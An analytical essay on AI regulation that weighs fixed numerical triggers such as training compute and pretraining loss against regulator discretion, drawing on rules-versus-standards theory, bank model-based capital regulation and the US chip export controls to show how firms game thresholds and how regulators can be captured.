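# Fixed triggers or regulator judgment for AI: gaming against capture

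## Rules, standards and discretion in AI regulation

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to settle which models need special treatment before release, and who decides. Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week. Its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, was 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One country requires a safety licence for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An official there confirms that the model is below the threshold, and the developer releases it on Monday. A neighbouring country bans the release of any model that is not "reasonably safe" and has a regulator decide what that means for each model. The regulator's staff read the developer's test results, ask for more, notice that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and delay the release for three months.

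The second country seems to have done better here, but its staff learned nearly everything they know about the model from the developer. Different test results, or staff friendlier to the developer, could have led to a different answer, whereas the official with the two numbers didn't need anyone's opinion.

The licence requirement in the first country is a mechanical trigger, a legal consequence that follows automatically when a measured quantity crosses a line fixed in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets such a line for training compute. Legislators could also use a score on a test of dangerous abilities, or the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. (Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.) A trigger is one kind of rule, a legal command whose content is settled before anyone acts. "Reasonably safe" is a standard,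 a command whose content is settled afterwards, case by case. Standards in this sense are different from the technical standards that engineering bodies publish. Discretion is the regulator's legal freedom to choose among several decisions on the same facts. The official in the first country has none, while the regulator in the second has a great deal. A legislature can also grant discretion within fixed limits, called bounded discretion, such as a power to be stricter than a statutory minimum but never laxer.

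Lawyers were debating the choice between rules and standards long before computers existed. The common illustration, as Bodansky (2003) notes in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, is a pair of US Supreme Court judgments on drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Holmes laid down a rule that the driver must stop and look. In 1934 Justice Cardozo required "reasonable caution" instead. Drivers know exactly what to do under Holmes's rule, but they must stop even where stopping does no good. Cardozo's standard allows them to use common sense, but if there is a collision, they learn only afterward whether a court considers what they did reasonable.

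### When a law gets its content

Most later work builds on the economic treatment in *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, distinguishes the two purely by whether the law gets its content before people act, as with rules, or afterwards, as with standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a shorter restatement, uses the example of water pollution. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

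Rules and standards differ by degree, since a statute can give a partial list or name the criteria a court should use. The difference also depends more on what people can foresee than on the wording. If everyone knows that the court will follow a particular government study of toxic chemicals, Kaplow counts the law as essentially a rule, however vague its text. Precedent has a similar effect, because a tribunal turns part of a standard into a rule when it announces how it will treat a class of cases. An AI regulator who always deferred to the same public test would have something close to a trigger, and developers could prepare for that test just as they could for a number in a statute.

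How detailed a law is is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. People often confuse the two, assuming that rules are crude and standards subtle because a judge applying a standard may consider anything. Kaplow replies that no judge considers everything. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than what a jury would produce if simply asked what tax a person ought to pay. The biosafety guidelines for US laboratories are rules that specify even where to put handwashing sinks. A compute threshold is also a rule, but about as coarse as a rule can be, because it uses one number to represent everything that might make a model dangerous.

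Coarseness leads to two kinds of mistake. A law is overinclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses cases it should catch. A line at 10^26 operations would catch a very large model that only forecasts the weather, and it missed the skilled network intruder. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, hold that rules are often over- or underinclusive and that broad principles usually are not. Kaplow's point about juries gives some reason for caution, because a regulator with a week and two specialists will also sort models coarsely, only less visibly. A legislature unhappy with a one-number trigger can also write a more detailed rule, with exemptions and further tests, before it resorts to discretion.

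An agency decides on a licence before the activity begins, so Kaplow remarks that for licences the difference between setting a requirement's content in advance and setting it later "may be moot". The remaining choice is whether to decide a whole class of cases at once or to decide the same question repeatedly. In the opening example, however, the timing still matters, because the developer committed most of its money long before it applied. It had to guess what "reasonably safe" meant while designing the model, and the regulator interpreted the phrase only after the training run was over. Kaplow accepts that the analysis still holds to the extent that a later decision shapes earlier choices.

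### What each form costs

Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply, because a legislature writing a rule pays once, before anyone acts, to find out what is dangerous. Under a standard, the legislature spends less at the start, but each firm then has to make its own inquiries and pay advisers to predict the outcome, and each adjudicator has to investigate the danger again.

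To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that writing a rule costs 10 and each application costs 0.1, because checking a list takes little work. Writing a standard costs 2 and each application costs 1. After n cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1n and the standard 2 + n, so the totals are equal at about 8.9 cases. The standard is cheaper for up to eight cases, and the rule is cheaper from the ninth on. After three cases, the rule has cost 10.3 and the standard 5. After a hundred, the rule has cost 20 and the standard 102.

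The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends mostly on how often the law will apply. Kaplow recommends a rule for the fluids that dry cleaners and car workshops throw away, because there are many of these small businesses and few could work out the chemistry themselves. For a substance that hardly anyone handles, a rule might never be applied, and the research behind it would be wasted. A "case" here is any decision that the law guides, whether or not it ends in a dispute, so a rule that thousands of firms obey may be well worth making even if it produces almost no litigation.

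Rules affect conduct as well as cost. Because firms can easily learn what a rule requires, fewer of them give up harmless projects out of fear, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones in the mistaken belief that nobody will object. This can hold even if the regulator would judge more finely than any rule, because that judgment influences a developer's design only if the developer can predict it.

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner doubts that a legislature could carry out the comparison. It would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the probability of an accident among people who know the law and among people who do not, and the expected harm. A legislature that knew all this would know enough to write the rule. If it commissions studies to choose between the two forms, it must first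 decide whether the studies are worth their price, and that decision might call for a study too. Posner observes that in practice legislatures mostly copy earlier law. Companies do something similar, as when Anthropic modelled the tiers of safeguards in its safety policy on the laboratory biosafety levels.

Posner's objection seems right about exact calculation, but it does less to weaken the general direction of the argument. Posner grants that such models usefully draw attention to variables that nobody can measure precisely, and a legislator can often tell whether cases are many or few, and whether a rule would be easy or hard to write, without putting a figure on either.

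### Applying the comparison to frontier AI

By this reasoning, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, seems better suited to standards than to rules. A handful of companies build such models, and each releases only a few major ones a year, so a rule would apply to few cases, whereas a speed limit applies to millions of journeys. A rule would also be expensive to draft, because nobody is quite sure what a good one would contain. If the research behind the rule raises its cost from 10 to 50, it becomes cheaper than a standard only from the fifty-fourth case instead of the ninth.

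Suppose that new training methods keep making the rule obsolete and that the legislature must rewrite it each time at the original cost of 10, while the words "reasonably safe" can stay as they are. In the long run, the rule is then worthwhile only if each version lasts for at least twelve cases. Kaplow would dispute part of this. Legislatures and agencies often revise tax and environmental rules, and the law of negligence, a pure standard, hardly changes faster. The meaning of a standard may also change without any announcement, which makes it harder for firms to predict.

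Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, favour standards for now. They use the term "principle" for something close to Kaplow's standard, except that the developer interprets it first and the regulator then checks the interpretation. They recommend that legislators begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and move towards rules as good practice settles and regulators gain experience. A few duties could be rules already, such as a duty to report a specified list of facts about a model. In the meantime, regulators and outside auditors would watch developers closely, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

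They say their recommendation assumes that risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If any of these assumptions is wrong, they say, a heavier use of rules might be preferable. The recommendation depends most on the assumption about what regulators are good at. That assumption is also the easiest to doubt, because an official who cannot write a sound test for dangerous capabilities may not be able to tell whether the developer's own test is sound.

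Rules have the advantages of predictability and speed. A company planning an expensive training run wants to know in advance whether it can sell the result. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can live with this uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department but less so for a newcomer. Speed matters for safety as well as for business. A trigger takes effect on the day a threshold is crossed, without a hearing or backlog, whereas the regulator in the opening example needed three months and a good deal of cooperation.

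The small number of developers is also a weaker argument for standards than Kaplow's arithmetic suggests. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, keep Kaplow's assumption that a rule's content is set before firms act and a standard's afterwards, but suppose that only the firms know what precautions would cost them. The regulator wants precautions only where they are worth their cost. Under a standard, it can infer firms' costs from their conduct, which is an advantage over a rule. One of many small firms cannot sway the outcome by its own conduct, but a single large firm may hold back on precautions so that the regulator will settle for less.

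Suppose, again with invented numbers, that certain safeguards are worth 5 to the public and cost the developer 3 if it builds them in from the start, but 6 if it adds them to a finished model. A regulator who cares only about the total would want them built in from the start. But once the model exists without them, requiring them would cost 6 for a benefit of 5, so the regulator does not, and a developer that expects this never builds them in. A rule announced in advance avoids the problem if the regulator enforces it even when adding the safeguards costs more than they are worth, as Kotowski and colleagues assume it will. In their analysis, a standard can still be better when firms are large, if the regulator learns enough from a large firm's conduct. The analysis also implies that having few developers reduces the cost of case-by-case decisions but gives each developer more influence over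 them.

### Manipulated numbers and unfaithful regulators

The regulator in that example was honest, and the developer falsified nothing. Kaplow's cost comparison likewise assumes that the quantity in the rule keeps its meaning and that whoever applies the standard is trying to serve the public. Near the end of the 1997 entry, Kaplow notes that greater specificity may be a drawback in laws against tax evasion, because evaders can plan around it, and that regulators may care more about their own costs than about anyone else's, but he does not build these points into the comparison. Kotowski and colleagues set the avoidance of rules aside by assuming perfect enforcement.

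Firms can game a fixed trigger by changing the measured number without a corresponding change in the risk it was meant to track. Gaming is one cause of the wider pattern known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it used to measure.

A regulator is captured when its decisions come to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The extent of capture can be described as the regulator's bias, the gap between the strictness it prefers and the strictness that would be best for the public. How hard a firm tries to capture a regulator depends on the firm's stake, which is what it gains if the regulator hides or ignores unfavourable evidence.

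Information asymmetry can lead even an honest regulator to make mistakes, because the developer knows things about its model's risk that the regulator does not. Some of this knowledge is verifiable evidence, such as an authenticated test log, which a firm can hide but cannot forge. Economists also call this hard information. The developer can mislead the regulator without making a false statement, by choosing which logs to show.

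In the earlier example, the rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 per case to apply, while the standard costs 2 to write and 1 per case to apply. If the rule is a fixed trigger, the standard is applied by a regulator, and every wrong decision about a model costs the public 20, then changing only the error rates can change which option is cheaper. If the trigger gets 10 percent of models wrong and the regulator 5 percent, the trigger adds 1 per case in extra mistakes and saves only 0.9 in administration, so it is never cheaper, however many cases there are. If the regulator is captured and gets 15 percent wrong, the trigger becomes cheaper from the fifth case. If developers then learn to game the trigger until it gets 30 percent wrong, the captured regulator is cheaper from the first case.

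## How firms game a fixed trigger

The rise in the trigger's error rate from 10 to 30 percent in the last calculation was an assumption. In practice, the damage from gaming depends mostly on how much it costs a firm to lower the measured number and how much it costs to lower the risk itself.

Legislators can rarely measure risk directly, so they look through past cases for a proxy, something easy to measure that was high in the dangerous cases and low in the harmless ones. They then set a threshold and attach a consequence to crossing it, such as a licence requirement or a ban. Once the law is in force, every firm near the threshold has a reason to care about the proxy. The past cases all predate that incentive, so they don't show how firms behave under it.

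### A small model

Suppose a law requires a licence for any product that scores above 100 on some test, and the licence costs a firm 8 in fees, delay and lost sales. Before the law, a product's score equals its true risk. For each point it wants to take off the score, a firm can spend 0.5 on cosmetic changes that leave the risk unchanged, or 1.5 on making the product safer, which also lowers the risk by a point.

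A firm whose product scores 104 can pay 8 for the licence, 6 to lower the score to 100 by making the product safer, or 2 to lower it to 100 with cosmetic changes. It chooses the cosmetic changes because they cost least. The product then needs no licence, but its risk is still 104. If real safety had cost only 0.4 a point, the firm would have spent 1.6 on making the product safer, and the trigger would have worked as intended.

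A heavier consequence for crossing the trigger doesn't help. When the licence costs 8, cosmetic change pays for any product scoring between 100 and 116, because lowering the score by 16 points this way costs 8. If the licence cost 16, cosmetic change would pay for any product scoring up to 132. More firms would game the trigger, and none of them would switch to real safety, which would still cost three times as much. A fine for cheating can make real safety the cheaper choice, but only if what the firm is doing is illegal. Suppose the firm at 104 can avoid spending 6 on real safety only by filing a false report, which costs 2. Real safety is then cheaper if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 4.

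Suppose there are sixty firms, one at each whole-number score from 81 to 140. Before the law, one firm scores exactly 100. Afterwards, the fifteen firms from 101 to 115 lower their scores to 100, while those at 116 and above stay where they were because moving would gain them nothing. Economists call the cluster at 100 "bunching". Firms stop just under the line because each further point of reduction costs 0.5 and saves nothing. The sixteen firms that now score 100 have an average true risk of 107.5, so, as Goodhart's law predicts, a score of 100 no longer indicates the same risk as it did in the data behind the law.

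A regulator who knows the old distribution can see the heap of firms at 100 and the gap above it. The regulator can also use the width of the gap to estimate what it costs a firm to lower its score. Firms were willing to shed up to about sixteen points to save 8, so a point must cost roughly 0.5. But honest firms would bunch too. If real safety were the only way to lower the score, at 1.5 a point, the firms from 101 to 105 would also stop at exactly 100. Bunching is evidence that firms respond to the line, but the regulator needs some other measurement of the risk to find out whether they respond by gaming the score or by becoming safer.

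Much of the trouble comes from the sudden jump in the charge at the line, since a firm pays 8 at 101 and nothing at 100. A charge of 0.2 for every point above 100 would cost the firm at 140 the same 8, but no firm would spend 0.5 to remove a point and save 0.2. A sliding charge still gives every firm above the line a small reason to lower its number, which is enough where lowering it costs almost nothing.

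### Four ways under a line

Real laws leave firms more options than the model does. For example, a law might require a safety licence for any site storing more than 100 tonnes of a listed solvent, because large stores can cause large fires. A factory with 120 tonnes can change its process to need less solvent, which actually reduces the risk. It can redesign its operations to stay under the threshold, by holding 99 tonnes and taking deliveries more often. It can misreport, by declaring 99 tonnes while storing 120. Or it can shift the risk to something the law doesn't measure, by switching to an unlisted solvent that is just as flammable.

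An inspector with a gauge will catch the false form in an afternoon. Misreporting is much harder to catch when the firm reports its own estimates, because the inspector has no tank to measure and can only wait to see how the estimates turn out. The inspector can easily see the redesigned site but can't act on it, because 99 tonnes is legal. Determining whether the redesign reduced risk takes accident records, or an engineer's opinion on whether a smaller store with more tanker traffic is safer. The unlisted solvent is the easiest to miss, because everything on the factory's form is true and the inspector would have to think of looking for a substance that isn't on the list.

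### Misreported risk in German banks

Economists have measured misreporting most closely in banking. A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the loss if borrowers default. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany applied from 2007, a bank could keep to a standard approach, which fixed the capital for each class of loan, or adopt a model-based one. In the model-based approach, the bank's own statistical model estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a fixed formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

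Under the formula's usual assumptions, a company loan of €100 million requires about €7.4 million of capital if the estimated probability of default is 1 percent, and about €5.6 million if it is 0.5 percent. The requirement falls gradually, so every tenth of a point off the estimate saves some capital, and writing down a lower estimate takes very little effort. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, but they depended on the bank for much of what they knew about the model.

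Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the change with data on individual German loans. Banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, so loans under the old and new approaches existed side by side. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Behn and colleagues describe the central comparison, between loans to the same firm in the same year. Because the borrower is the same, its condition can't explain a difference in reported risk. The model-based loans had lower reported risk, larger prediction errors and higher interest rates.

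The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that borrowers defaulted 0.5 to 1 percentage point more often than the banks' internal estimates had predicted. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, and the formula assigned them less capital.

Honest error could explain part of this. The reform came just before a financial crisis, and a model built on calm years will underestimate defaults in a bad one. But the standard loans went through the same crisis. Banks also charged extra interest on loans that they were reporting as safer, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the loans were riskier than reported. Behn and colleagues found more underreporting in banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest forecasting errors would not obviously produce.

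None of this would prove that a particular bank understated the risk of a particular loan, because a borrower with a true default probability of 0.5 percent does sometimes default. Among 1,000 such loans, a supervisor would expect about five defaults in a year, and fifteen would look suspicious, but the supervisor has to wait out the year and then rule out a recession as the cause. By then the bank has already benefited from the lower capital requirement.

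The case also weakens the previous section's suggestion that a legislature unhappy with a crude rule can write a more detailed one. The model-based approach was far more detailed than what it replaced, and it did worse because its key input came from firms that gained by skewing it. Behn and colleagues report that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), points to the advantages of simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky each asset is. A bank can't improve that ratio with an optimistic estimate of risk, but it can replace safe loans with risky ones without changing the ratio. The simpler rule may still be better if supervisors can detect that shift more easily than misreporting.

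### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia responded to American export controls by redesigning a chip, without falsifying its specifications. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both a threshold for computing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it didn't need a licence.

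The A800 was only partly an evasion. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together, so a slower link between them is a real handicap. But the handicap was modest. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's next chip slowed down in the same way.

In October 2023 the bureau rewrote the limits. It dropped the test for data exchange and relied on total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and on performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance was 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size.

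The H20 computed far more slowly than the chips it replaced, so the new limits reduced what China could buy. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the flagship H100 had, and the limits didn't cover memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a model after training. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 Is a Powerful Chip* quotes the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China as saying that the H20 "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. He was arguing against renewed sales at the time, and the H800 probably contributed too.

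After that the government stopped relying on the fixed threshold. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China. On December 8 President Trump announced that they could sell much more powerful chips there, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much as the H20.

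The legal change followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export such chips with case-by-case review. Some fixed conditions remained. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. Sales to China could not exceed half of the volume sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and that applications to export them from other countries still faced the presumption of denial. A Taiwanese company manufactures the H200, so the chips had to enter the United States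 on their way to China. The government collected its 25 percent there as a tariff, and so earned money from sales that its own officials had to approve.

The easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and that the bureau approved more than 879,000. The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, and smaller numbers for Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

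More serious accusations concern how officials used their freedom. Three unnamed people told The Information that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In December 2026, CBS News reported that insiders accused the commerce secretary and deputies of obstructing investigations (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). The department says it acted "strictly by the book" in one smuggling inquiry, into the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. Nobody has announced charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

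These facts are consistent with capture but don't prove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. The president had announced the policy openly, and the bureau defended it by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. If that is right, the public gained along with Nvidia. Nvidia had kept its Chinese market under the limits of 2022 and 2023 mainly by redesigning chips, but case-by-case licensing made it depend on persuading officials.

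Washington's approval did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing also restricted H200 imports. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries reached China in August under Beijing's case-by-case import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, and in November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

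Washington has since moved partway back towards numerical triggers. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes a bill from Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20. The committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with an added two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

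Under the limits on shipments, a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) mentions, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

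An operator could try to stay below 12 million by spreading the work over several sites, so the rule adds together data centres that share their work over a network. The law firm Morrison Foerster published advice for operators on the day the rule took effect, four days after the bureau released it. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites check whether the rule would count those sites together, and consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and much of what companies do in response may be honest compliance.

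### When redrawing the line is too slow

A defender of fixed triggers can accept that firms game them and still prefer them, because gaming costs money and not every firm can afford it. In the model, twenty-five of the forty firms that started above the line stayed there. Nvidia had to design special chips for China, and its customers there got worse chips than customers elsewhere.

Gaming of this kind is also easy to see. Nvidia published the A800's specifications, and anyone could compare 400 with 600. The bureau could change the rule without proving what Nvidia had intended. The licensing decisions of 2026, by contrast, stayed confidential until Mast used a special legal power to publish them, and much of the evidence about how officials reached them still comes from anonymous sources.

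A redrawn line works only until firms adapt to it, so this defence depends on how quickly they adapt compared with how quickly the regulator redraws it. Suppose a working line prevents 10 units of harm a month and the regulator redraws it once a year. The line prevents 90 of a possible 120 units a year if firms need nine months to get around each version, but only 10 if they need one month. The first chip limits were close to the one-month case, since the A800 appeared after about a month and the bureau took almost a year to respond. The 2023 limits reduced computing performance more sharply, but the H20 stayed on sale until April 2025.

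The regulator also has to notice that the threshold has failed. This took no investigation with the A800, but the German supervisors would have had to wait for defaults to accumulate. When firms misreport an estimate or move risk where nobody measures it, most of the delay may come before anyone proposes a new threshold.

Redrawing a trigger also requires a decision, and firms can lobby against it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal came only in November 2026, and in the meantime it was unclear which parts of the old system still applied.

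Even a fast regulator is too slow if the harm done before it acts is permanent. The chips that Nvidia sold before October 2023 stayed in Chinese data centres, and later limits could not recover them. The 2026 rule can cover existing arrangements because renting is a continuing service. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download is more like selling the chips, because a later rule cannot recall the copies.

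## Gaming of compute, loss and capability thresholds for AI

Officials could check Nvidia's chips against the export limits by reading a data sheet, but AI models don't come with one. Most of what a regulator might want to measure happens inside the developer's data centres, and the developer usually does the measuring. Laws and proposals so far rely on training compute, pretraining loss or scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and each of these measures can fail to reflect the risk in a different way.

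### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which is now in force. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each release, according to the National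 Law Review, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York's uses the same threshold.

Compute appeals to legislators because developers can predict it and can't easily hide it. Before training starts, a developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its parameters (adjustable values) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a hundred days at 40 percent of their top speed. Computing on that scale leaves electricity bills and rental contracts, which an inspector can compare with the developer's report.

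The link between compute and danger is loose. With similar methods, a larger training run produces a more capable model, but developers keep changing the methods.

One such method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^26 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of examples. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^24. Training a small model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, made up of those examples and some other text, takes another 6 × 10^24. The EU Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as part of training, so the small model's total is 8 × 10^24, which is still below both the European and the American thresholds. The small model may have inherited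 much of the large one's skill, but its total doesn't include the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model unless the regulator counts them toward both models.

Synthetic data can also improve a model without a larger model to copy. A model can write thousands of short programs, run them and keep only the ones that work. Its successor may learn more per token from those programs than from ordinary web pages, and so become more capable with the same number of training operations.

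Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, rewards a model for completing tasks correctly. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that SB 53 counts the operations used for this stage and for any later fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't exclude them from the total by renaming the stage. But the threshold counts all operations equally, even though one used to reward good hacking may add far more hacking skill than one used to predict web text.

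Reasoning at the time of use doesn't count as training. If a model breaks into a network on 5 percent of independent attempts, and can tell when it has succeeded, fifty attempts give it a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once. The user pays for the extra attempts, and the training compute doesn't change.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects it may be possible to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

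The disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" still allows the very largest Claude models to be above the line. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for some of Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models, and lowered the estimate after the disclosure. It seems that even people who follow the subject closely can't count a developer's operations from outside.

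None of this looks like gaming. A company that trimmed its training runs to escape SB 53 would probably stop just under 10^26, and Anthropic was often well below that. Developers would look for methods that use less compute even if no law existed, because they save money. In the small model of the previous section, a firm lost 0.5 for every point it took off its score, whereas here the firm benefits from lowering the number. The threshold therefore becomes less effective over time even if every developer is honest.

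Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would help for a while, but if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 10^25 two years later. A lower threshold would also cover more companies as chips get cheaper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a draft bill with that threshold, which he attributed to Anthropic, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A revenue test like California's would answer much of this objection, but it would also exempt small companies with dangerous models from the heavier duties.

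California's legislators expected their compute threshold to become outdated, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the result. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria, so a department that took them seriously might keep a compute threshold long after it had stopped identifying the dangerous models.

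### Pretraining loss

Loss falls with better training methods as well as bigger training runs, so it should track ability more closely than compute does. To measure it, a developer runs the model on text it was not trained on and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

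On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. A single number would cover a broad range of abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test. Perplexity keeps improving after models reach the top of ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The proposal is voluntary, but a legislature could turn the same number into a trigger. More capable models have lower perplexity, so a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is.

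Pachocki also released OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample is small. Outsiders can't check this because the code is private.

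Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it misses reinforcement learning, developers can game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

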